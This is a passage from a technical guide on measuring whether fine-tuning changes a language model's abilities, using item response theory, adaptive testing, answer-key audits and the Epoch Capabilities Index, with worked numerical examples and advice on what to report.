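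However, a better fit does not guarantee better measurement. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the first three versions to about 100 models' answers on translated benchmarks. For each version, they kept the half of the items that were most informative under that version and checked whether those items ranked new models in the same order as the full test. On MMLU, the rank correlation was 1.00 for the one-parameter model, 0.83 for the two-parameter model and 0.69 for the three-parameter model, compared with about 0.7 for a random half of the items. The two-parameter model is a reasonable default, but its conclusions are worth checking against the one-parameter model.

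### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. The data are a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 for each answer. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a common way to estimate both:

1. Start with rough abilities, for example from each model's accuracy.
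2. Hold the abilities fixed and find the difficulty and discrimination that make each item's answers most probable.
3. Hold the item values fixed and find the ability that makes each model's answers most probable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The software therefore has to fix the scale, often by giving the models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As a result, an ability of 1.2 from one fit is not comparable with 1.2 from another, and an evaluator has to put the base and fine-tuned models on the same scale before comparing them.

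The usual software can fail on large tables. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested a standard package on six benchmarks with 2,211 models each, and it found no solution for four of them. Their own method, which updates abilities, discriminations and difficulties in turn, worked on all six and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative.

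### Equal accuracy, different abilities

Suppose model A answers 100 items of difficulty −1, model B answers 100 items of difficulty +1, and each gets 70 right. In the one-parameter model, a 70% success rate means ability exceeds difficulty by ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. A's ability is therefore −0.15 and B's is 1.85, each with a standard error of 0.22. These estimates predict that A would get only 24% of B's items right, while B would get 95% of A's.

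An evaluator could face this problem if they replace old questions with harder ones after testing the base model but before testing the fine-tuned one. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates similar cases, with missing answers and large gaps in difficulty, and finds that simple averages become misleading while IRT recovers the true abilities. The simulations outside language tasks favored IRT because a two-parameter model generated their data. The paper acknowledges that the result still needs to be confirmed on real data.

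If both models answer the same items, the one-parameter ability depends only on how many they get right, so it ranks them exactly as accuracy does. In the two-parameter model, it also matters which items they get right. Suppose a test has 50 items with a = 2 and 50 with a = 0.5, all of difficulty 0. Model C gets 40 of the sharper items and 30 of the others right, and model D gets 30 and 40. Both score 70%, but the estimated ability is the value of θ at which

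Σ a × (observed answer) = Σ a × P

The left side is 2 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 95 for C and 2 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 80 for D. Solving for θ gives an ability of 0.70 for C and 0.34 for D, with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.14. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

*Position* (2025) uses this property to argue that IRT defines capability differently from accuracy, and that evaluators should say which definition they mean. IRT can miss losses that accuracy would show. In Takayama and Shimizu's fit to MMLU, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items had a discrimination of zero. These items have no weight in the equation above, so a fine-tuned model could get all of them wrong without any change in its estimated ability, even though its accuracy would fall by up to 45 points.

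### How informative an item is

Information measures how precisely an answer locates a model's ability. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-probability of the observed answer is

x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

In the two-parameter model, P rises with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), so the slope of this log-probability with respect to θ is a(x − P). The information is the variance of that slope. Since x has a variance of P(1 − P), the result is

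I = a²P(1 − P)

An item gives the most information when the chance of success is 50%, where P(1 − P) = 0.25. At 98% it is 0.0196, about one-thirteenth as much. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total. The table applies this to 500 equally difficult items with a = 1.

| Share answered correctly | Information per item | Standard error of ability | Equivalent number of items at 50% |
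|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.09 | 500 |
| 78% | 0.172 | 0.11 | 343 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.15 | 180 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 0.26 | 58 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.32 | 39 |

In the invented medical example, the base model scored 97% on general knowledge. If the 500 items are equally difficult, they provide as much information about its ability as 58 items whose difficulty matches that ability. Guessing reduces the information further. When ability equals difficulty, an item with a = 1 provides 0.25 units of information without guessing, but only 0.15 with a 25% chance of a lucky guess.

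Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied the four-parameter model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated the parameters from 12 models' answers, using a pair of small neural networks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. These models date from around 2024, so the gap is probably wider for today's best models.

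The researchers then chose the 1,000 most informative items and compared the resulting model ranking with one based on human preferences. They used Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among the stronger models, it was 0.90 for the selected items and 0.24 for all 41,871. These values match a comparison of seven models in which the ranking from the selected items agreed with the human ranking on 20 of the 21 pairs, and the ranking from the full set agreed on 13. With weaker models included, selecting items raised the coefficient only from 0.64 to 0.69.

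This is encouraging evidence for choosing items by information, but it comes from only seven models. Those seven were among the 12 whose answers determined the item values, and each item's four parameters were estimated from only 12 answers. Zhou and colleagues found that the estimates were fairly stable when they refitted the method to part of the items, but they did not report a similar check with different models, which would be a harder test.

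### Comparing a base and a fine-tuned model

To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, an evaluator first needs item values from many other models. Estimating these values is called calibration. It requires each model's answers to individual items, which developers often do not publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should, and shows how such data can reveal poor items. Once the data are available, the procedure has five steps:

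1. **Choose the calibration models.** They should range from weaker than the fine-tuned model to stronger than the base, and should not include many near-copies of one model.
2. **Remove uninformative items.** If every calibration model gets an item right, or every one gets it wrong, the answers cannot show how difficult it is.
3. **Fit the item values and then hold them fixed.** The comparison pair should not influence them.
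4. **Give both models the same items.** The evaluator then estimates each ability, with a 95% interval, on the shared scale.
5. **Add harder items where information is low.** Some calibration models have to answer the new items together with old ones, because the common items link the new difficulties to the existing scale.

Suppose calibration shows that 300 of the 500 arithmetic items in the invented example have a difficulty of −2 and the other 200 have a difficulty of 0, all with a = 1. The base model answers 450 items correctly, so its estimated ability is 1.38 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.69). The fine-tuned model answers 390 correctly, so its estimated ability is 0.33 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56). The fall of 1.05 has a standard error of 0.19, so it is more than five standard errors from zero.

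McNemar's test had already found this loss without any calibration. If both models answered the same items and the test has enough headroom, IRT does little to help determine whether the score fell. Here it mainly lets the evaluator compare losses from tests of different difficulty on one scale, provided that the tests were calibrated on responses from the same models.

The method is better suited to general knowledge. The base model answers 97% of the 500 existing items correctly, so they provide a total information of 14.6. Adding 100 items that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides another 25 and cuts the standard error of its ability from 0.26 to 0.16. The evaluator should choose these items by their calibrated difficulty, not by whether the base model missed them.

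The intervals above treat the item values as exact. Errors in the difficulties matter less when both models answer the same items, because a difficulty that is too high raises both ability estimates. This is another reason to keep most items in common.

### Choosing items adaptively

An adaptive test gives a model one item, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and chooses the next item to be the most informative at that estimate. Strong models soon get harder items than weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items chosen this way could recover the full score on several safety benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97–99%.

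Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, predicted models' scores on tasks that the test had not sampled. Their method estimates several abilities instead of one. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials, they calibrated the items on 55 models and tested the method on the other ten. After 16 adaptively chosen items, its average error on 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points. When the method also accounted for the cost of each item, it reached this accuracy with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

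The method gives a rough picture of a new model from impressively few items, but it is less suited to finding losses from fine-tuning. Its average error of nearly 7 points is larger than many of the losses an evaluator would want to find, and using 128 items reduced it only to just under 6. The predictions also rely on abilities rising and falling together, as they do across ordinary models. If fine-tuning damages arithmetic alone and few of the 16 items require it, the method will probably predict a normal arithmetic score.

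Adaptive testing is therefore more useful for screening dozens of saved versions than for approving the final one. Even during screening, each version should answer a fixed set of items for every protected ability, because the evaluator cannot count flips between two models that answered different questions.

### Finding faulty items

IRT can also help find items with wrong answer keys. Stronger models are normally more likely to give the keyed answer, so if they are less likely to, the key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) turns this idea into a score. It fits each item's answers twice, once with the upper limit d fixed at 1, so that success rises with ability, and once with d fixed at 0, so that success falls. The better the second fit is relative to the first, the more suspicious the item.

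They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. After removing 1,822 uninformative items, mostly ones that the models answered identically, they applied the score to the other 19,164. Of the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key. Among all 874 items that the second curve fitted better, 81% either had a wrong key or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5% on its own top 200. An evaluator who does not want to fit an IRT model can therefore get most of the benefit by reading the items that strong models miss.

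GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts behind these percentages after reviewing the judgments of several strong models. Since the method also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key, an error those models share could make the method look more accurate than it is. Land and Bikel also note that stronger models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer that weaker ones reach only by chance. They therefore recommend using the score to choose items for review, not to change the key automatically.

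Faulty items were more common in some tests than in others. The method flagged five of roughly 1,300 items in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, but 112 of the 360 hardest chat items in RM-Bench, a test of models that judge answers. Where faults are common, fine-tuning can lower a model's score by teaching it the right answer to a question whose answer key is wrong. The evaluator should drop confirmed faults from both models' results, preferably before seeing which model benefits.

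### Using answer probabilities

When a model has to choose an option immediately, it assigns a probability to each one. Suppose the correct option gets 99% before fine-tuning and 70% after. Both answers count as right, so accuracy does not change, but the probabilities show that the model has become less certain.

Takayama and Shimizu extend the two-parameter model to use such probabilities alongside ordinary right-or-wrong answers. In their fitting equations, a probability of 0.70 replaces the 1 or 0. Their simulations used 100 items and started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the uncertainty in the item values slightly more than adding another 100 models without them. But they chose how much the simulated probabilities varied, so the benefit could be smaller with real models.

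They also applied the method to MMLU results from two public sources, covering 6,544 model entries. One source had probabilities and the other had right-or-wrong answers. The 22 models that appeared in both tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong answers. Much of the difference seems to come from the format, because converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong answers brought the two sources' accuracy much closer. If an evaluator used one format for the base model and the other for the fine-tuned model, this shift could look like an effect of training.

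Probabilities could make a nearly saturated test more sensitive to losses, but fine-tuning can also change a model's confidence without changing its ability. A fall in probability is therefore a reason to run harder items, but it isn't sufficient evidence of a loss. Many commercial services do not provide the probabilities, and models that reason before answering may have no direct equivalent.

### Perfect scores and small calibration sets

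IRT cannot recover differences between two models that answer every item correctly. A perfect score is always more probable at a higher ability, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. Software often avoids this with a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible before seeing the answers. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 50 on items of difficulty 0 with a = 1. A prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives an estimated ability of 2.8. Changing only the standard deviation to 2 raises the estimate to 3.9. Under either prior, two models with perfect scores would get identical estimates, even if one was far more able.

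The same problem affects items. An item that every model gets right has no finite difficulty estimate, and an item that perfectly separates the weaker models from the stronger has no finite discrimination estimate. These cases are common in AI evaluation because a benchmark may have answers from only a few dozen models, while exams for people often have thousands of test-takers.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well estimates of item discrimination hold up on new models. They split their models into two halves, fitted each separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. Adding priors that pull extreme item values towards typical ones raised this to 68%. On HarmBench, a similar test, the figure rose from 38% to 76%. An item's information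 is proportional to the square of its discrimination, a², so an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has 46% of the information estimated from the first half. An evaluator who picks the items with the highest estimated discrimination will therefore get intervals that are too narrow, even with priors.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster alternatives could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Calibration sets often have both problems, since many public models are variants of a few families.

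The number of models needed depends on the purpose. In the audit of faulty items, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had real faults with 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. In the one-parameter model, the standard error of a difficulty estimate from 100 models is roughly 0.20 if half of them get the item right and 0.46 if 95% do. With 30 models, the standard errors rise to roughly 0.37 and 0.84. An evaluator with only a dozen calibration models is probably better off using accuracy and McNemar's test.

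### When one ability value hides a loss

A more basic limit is that item values from other models assume that the same items are hard for everyone. Fine-tuning can change that. In the item-by-item comparison, 45 of the 75 lost arithmetic answers came from 100 questions on converting units. Suppose these questions have the same mix of difficulties as the rest, and that three of the 15 gains were also among them. The evaluator can hold the item values fixed and estimate a separate ability for each group:

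| Items | Base model correct | Fine-tuned model correct | Base ability | Fine-tuned ability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 450 | 390 | 1.38 | 0.33 | −1.05 |
| 100 on converting units | 90 | 48 | 1.38 | −1.33 | −2.71 |
| 400 on other topics | 360 | 342 | 1.38 | 0.92 | −0.46 |

The single ability estimate for all 500 items describes neither group well. IRT predicts that a model of ability 0.33 will answer 78 of the unit questions correctly, but the fine-tuned model answers 48, a shortfall of more than seven standard errors. A hospital that relied on the overall estimate would badly underestimate the risk of dose-conversion errors.

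Land and Bikel applied the same approach to six reward models, which developers train to score answers by how much people would like them. These models did better than their own average on tests of preferences and worse on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units. Their overall ability estimates therefore overstated how well they would do on factual questions.

The technical name for this problem is differential item functioning: test-takers of equal overall ability, but from different groups, have different chances of answering an item correctly. A common check fits a regression to the answers on one item:

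ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂ × group

If β₂ is clearly different from zero, the item is easier or harder for one group than ability alone would predict. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) applies this check to exam questions that a language model wrote for students, and its results show how the check can fail. One item has an estimated shift of 76.6 log-odds units, when a shift of 5 is enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 99%. This is probably because one group's answers were nearly all the same, which produces the runaway estimates described above. The check also compared stronger students with weaker ones, so group membership overlapped heavily with ability.

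Dhar and colleagues set a better example. They tested whether translation changed the difficulty of individual test items for about 100 language models. Because some languages are harder overall, they first aligned each language's scale with English. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking had changed least across languages as anchor items for this alignment. They then tested the remaining items for shifts in difficulty, correcting for the number of tests. On average, 48.3% of these items had shifted significantly in a translated set of grade-school mathematics problems. The average was 31.8% in a translated version of MMLU, where the figure for Swahili was 69%.

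English item values are therefore a poor basis for judging a model fine-tuned to work in Swahili. The items may shift more than the results show, because the researchers tested only difficulty. Discrimination varied too much between languages to provide reliable anchors, and testing each item's guessing parameter would have required many more models.

A single fine-tuned model gives only one answer per item in a normal run, which is too little data to test each item separately. The evaluator can group items by topic, as in the table, or run each item many times. A developer with a dozen or more models fine-tuned on similar data could compare the whole group with ordinary models.

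A person-fit statistic can help when nobody knows which topics to check. It measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is at its estimated ability, so a model that fails several easy items while passing hard ones fits poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had instructed to be extremely cautious, either in one category of harmful request or when a trigger phrase appeared. The statistic caught at least 80% of these cases with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It has not been shown to work as well for damage from fine-tuning, but damage confined to one topic could produce a similar pattern.

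Person-fit cannot detect a model that has become uniformly worse, because its answers still fit the pattern expected at a lower ability. Anchor items can also hide a loss. If fine-tuning makes every item, including the anchors, two units harder, aligning the scales removes the whole loss and no item looks unusual. If it makes the anchors harder but leaves one topic unchanged, that topic will appear to have become easier. The evaluator therefore needs the change in overall ability as well as the shifts between topics, and should choose the anchors before looking at the fine-tuned model's answers.

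## Placing whole benchmarks and several abilities on common scales

When developers publish only a total score for each benchmark, a method similar to item response theory can still work. It treats each benchmark as one item with its own difficulty and uses the score, a number between 0 and 1, in place of a right or wrong answer. This can put two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. But a single number for overall capability may barely change when fine-tuning badly damages one ability.

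### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a scale of this kind called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the version in use in late 2026, which gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

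C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter item response formula applied to whole benchmarks, so a model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that where guessing would earn points, Epoch first rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. On a four-option test, a score of 62% becomes (62 − 25) / 75, or 49%.

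Actual scores scatter around the expected score. Epoch models this scatter with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and gives it a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is a noise level that Epoch estimates for each benchmark. If σ is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and 3.4 points at 97%. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch clips the scores to between 0.001 and 0.999. A perfect score therefore enters the calculation as 99.9%.

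With 500 items, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of only 2.2 points at 50% accuracy. The noise term is larger because it also includes whatever makes a particular model unusually good or bad at that benchmark. If fine-tuning lowers performance on only one benchmark, the drop can therefore be mistaken for noise.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It publishes each model's average plausible value with a 90% interval. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after the rescaling for guessing. The fit then uses all of a qualifying model's scores, including those near 0 or 1. The invented medical model would not qualify, because it has only three accuracy scores.

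Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other model describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

### How slope limits what a benchmark can detect

Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML tests machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

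| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If a model's capability fell from 150 to 145, its expected score would drop by 24 points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML. For a stronger model that fell from 165 to 160, the formula gives a drop from 98% to 96% on ARC-AGI and from 83% to 76% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, is more sensitive near its own difficulty, but its scores approach 100% sooner as capability rises.

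Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale. An evaluator who roughly knows the base model's ability can use a steep benchmark with a difficulty close to that level. If training might change the model's ability a lot, a shallow benchmark is safer.

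### How the scale outlasts its benchmarks

Suppose a model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The model's capability is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 27.7 points apart. A later model that scores 80% on the hard benchmark is 27.7 points more capable than the first, although scores on the easy benchmark would rise only from 80% to 98.5%.

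Epoch AI illustrates such a sequence with three mathematics benchmarks. The index values come from an earlier release.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath (research-level problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 136 | – | 38% | 6% |
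| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

The models tested on both benchmarks have to include some that score near neither the bottom nor the top of the scale. In this dataset, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, and they got 82–92% on GSM8K and 1–7% on the mock AIME. These scores show that the mock AIME is much harder, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much harder. The index can do better because it includes other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a count of 41 benchmarks in total.

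### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues fitted their original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They excluded models with three or fewer scores. They used least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and did not include models' release dates or the amount of computing power used to train them.

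The resulting capabilities closely tracked an outside measure, the length of software task that a model can complete. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The estimated pace of progress also depended little on which benchmarks were included. Over 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median was 0.54 capability units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, although the 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64.

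This is good evidence that the scale reflects real overall progress, but its predictions of individual scores are much rougher. In cross-validation on scores left out of the fit, the mean squared error was 0.0098, which implies a typical error of about 10 points. The 12-point arithmetic loss in the invented example would hardly stand out from errors of that size.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The data include results that outside groups obtained with different prompts and software. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Without item data, someone could also split one benchmark into two similar halves and nearly double its influence on the result. (Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there.)

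The spacing of the scale is also open to dispute. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. Ho and colleagues found that predictions were about as good when they replaced the S-shaped curve with straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%. This supports the objection, because it means the data do not settle which spacing is right. The doubt applies much less to the order of models that are far apart.

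### A fine-tuned model on a single scale

The index works well for comparisons over several years, when no single test covers the whole period. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans about five and a half months of progress at the faster rate, which is too wide for judging most fine-tunes.

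Vicuna 13B, an early chatbot, is a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. Epoch puts the base model at 99.9 (90% interval 90.0 to 106.3) and Vicuna at 93.9 (81.4 to 102.4), so the estimates do not show whether the training reduced overall capability. In the earlier release, Vicuna was only 0.6 points behind and scored higher than the base model on GSM8K (28% compared with 21%). Values from different releases are therefore not comparable.

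Even a precise estimate of a single capability can hide a large loss. Suppose a base model scores 50% on each of nine benchmarks, all with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1. After fine-tuning, its two mathematics scores fall to 20% and the other seven stay the same. If we hold the difficulty and slope fixed and fit capability by least squares, the best fit predicts the new average score, 43.3%. The estimated capability falls by only 2.7 points on the capability scale. If two medical scores also rose to 80%, the estimate would not change from its original value.

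A simple safeguard is to report the gap between each actual score and the score the index predicts. In the first case, the index predicts 43.3% for mathematics, but the model scores 20%. Ho and colleagues used such gaps to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a picture was taken.

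Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. The first two keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that domain. In the nine-benchmark example, the mathematics index would fall by 13.9 points instead of 2.7. The cybersecurity index needs a separate fit with 34 additional benchmarks because the general index includes hardly any on that subject.

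A domain index requires only two benchmarks per model, too few to estimate uncertainty well. Epoch computes part of its uncertainty interval by repeatedly resampling the model's scores, and two scores can produce only three different combinations. If both scores imply the same capability, resampling adds no uncertainty, however unrepresentative the two tests are. Epoch also warns that the domain indexes cannot show whether mathematics is improving faster than other abilities over the long term, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

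### Two ways to combine several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities instead of one. In a compensatory model, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and a difficulty d, the simplest version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)))

More flexible versions multiply each ability by a weight, called a loading, which says how much the item or benchmark depends on it. In a noncompensatory model, the item needs both abilities, so the two chances of success multiply:

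P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

Suppose a medical model has an ability of 3 in reading and −1 in arithmetic, and all the difficulties are 0. The compensatory formula gives it an 88% chance of success, and the noncompensatory formula gives it 0.95 × 0.27, or 26%. Calculating a dose from a patient's notes is probably closer to the noncompensatory case, because a model that reads the notes correctly can still multiply wrongly.

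### Evidence that models differ in more than one way

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after accounting for this shared pattern. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation among models. The first component gives positive weight to all the main benchmarks and explains about half the variation. The second gives positive weight to tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had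 the five highest scores on it.

The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. The analysis also filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which could affect the pattern. Epoch treats the component as slight evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately, rather than improving them all by raising one underlying ability. The medical fine-tune of Qwen is more direct evidence that abilities can move in opposite directions, since its MMLU score rose while its GSM8K score collapsed.

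Including people on the scale makes the need for several axes clearer. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern. In 2026, researchers extended the index to four axes, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. They also added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

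But only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of axes. The researchers got consistent axes only after assuming that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The second assumption is reasonable for forecasting but a poor fit for evaluating fine-tuned models, because it biases the estimates against showing the losses an evaluator wants to find. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

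### Two planning abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used answers to individual items, which allow a stronger test. They tested 11 open-weight models from three families on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds, with different amounts of reasoning. They then compared versions with one to four abilities.

A noncompensatory version with two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. It raised accuracy in predicting held-out answers from 84.7% to 86.1%, while a two-ability compensatory version stayed at 84.7%. The first ability, labeled operational reasoning, is judging whether an action is allowed and what it would change. The second, labeled structural enumeration, is working out which situations are reachable. Larger models were much better at the first but hardly better at the second.

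Separating the two abilities improves prediction only slightly, but an intervention provides better evidence that they are distinct. When the researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a complete, correct list of reachable situations, its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. In the two-ability fit, its structural enumeration improved and its operational reasoning showed no clear change, as the interpretation predicts. The study covers one benchmark and models of at most 27 billion parameters, so the same division may not hold for the strongest models.

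### Profiles with dozens of abilities

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models. The abilities include areas of knowledge, such as geometry, and ways of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a sample of the labels. A neural network then estimated the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties from the models' answers.

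The profiles predicted fairly well whether a model would answer unseen questions correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned the first a higher chance of success 80–89% of the time within a benchmark and 77–86% across benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in each of the three benchmarks, 14 had rank correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks.

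These results are better evidence for the method's predictions than for its ability labels. A model that is good at mathematics in general will tend to score well on algebra questions in different benchmarks, even if the method cannot separate algebra from geometry. The researchers also compared each estimated ability with accuracy on the questions labelled with that ability, but this is a weak test because the estimates come from answers to the same kind of questions.

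Estimates were least reliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions. With ten questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points for one model and 22 for the difference between two independent scores. A profile like this could suggest that fine-tuning had damaged trigonometry, but the evaluator would need many more trigonometry questions to confirm it.

### What more axes cost

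The one-axis fit by Ho and colleagues has 253 adjustable values, with about five benchmark scores to estimate each one. A four-axis fit would need four abilities for each of the 179 models, plus four loadings and a difficulty for each of the 38 benchmarks. That makes about 900 values, with about one and a half scores for each. With fewer scores per value, the estimates become less certain and depend more on assumptions about which values are plausible.

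The meaning of the axes is also partly a choice. In a compensatory model with loadings, an analyst could replace "mathematics" and "coding" with "the average of mathematics and coding" and "the difference between them", adjust the loadings, and get exactly the same predictions. Restrictions such as requiring positive loadings reduce this freedom but may not remove it. An axis name is therefore an interpretation of the benchmarks that load on it, and it needs outside evidence, such as an intervention that changes one ability but not the others.

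Extra axes may still miss the damage from fine-tuning, because the method learns them from how ordinary models differ. If arithmetic and unit conversion rise and fall together across those models, they will share an axis, and no axis will show damage to unit conversion alone. The two correlated qualities in the emotional-support study diverged in the same way.

### How much detail to use

A single index is enough for studying progress over several years or for roughly comparing models tested on different benchmarks. A base model and its fine-tuned version can be tested on the same benchmarks, so the index adds little information beyond the sub-scores and should not be used to decide whether the new version is safe to release.

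A domain index is worth adding when each domain has several benchmarks with headroom and their difficulties and slopes are already known. The evaluator can then hold those values fixed and estimate only one number per domain for each model. With only two or three benchmarks, separate scores are clearer.

Estimating several abilities at once makes sense when many models have answered the same items and the abilities matter separately to users. Before relying on the result, the evaluator should check that repeated runs produce the same axes and that the extra axes improve predictions of held-out answers. Profiles with dozens of abilities are best for deciding what to investigate after a sub-score has fallen. If the medical model's profile suggests a weakness in unit conversion, testing both models on 200 new unit-conversion questions will give much better evidence than fitting a more elaborate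 model to the old answers.

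## Reporting the result

Comparing the two models shows the evaluator which abilities improved, which got worse and how certain each change is, but readers can't recover this from the average alone. The table lists what a written report should include and what readers could miss without each item.

| What to report | What readers could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Both models' scores on every test, with the number of items | A loss that gains elsewhere cancel out |
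| Each change with its paired 95% interval | Whether chance could explain the change |
| The base model's headroom | A flat score on a test that was too easy to show a change |
| Items lost and items gained | Damage that new successes on the same test offset |
| Share of judged answers at the top and bottom marks | Very bad answers behind an unchanged mean |
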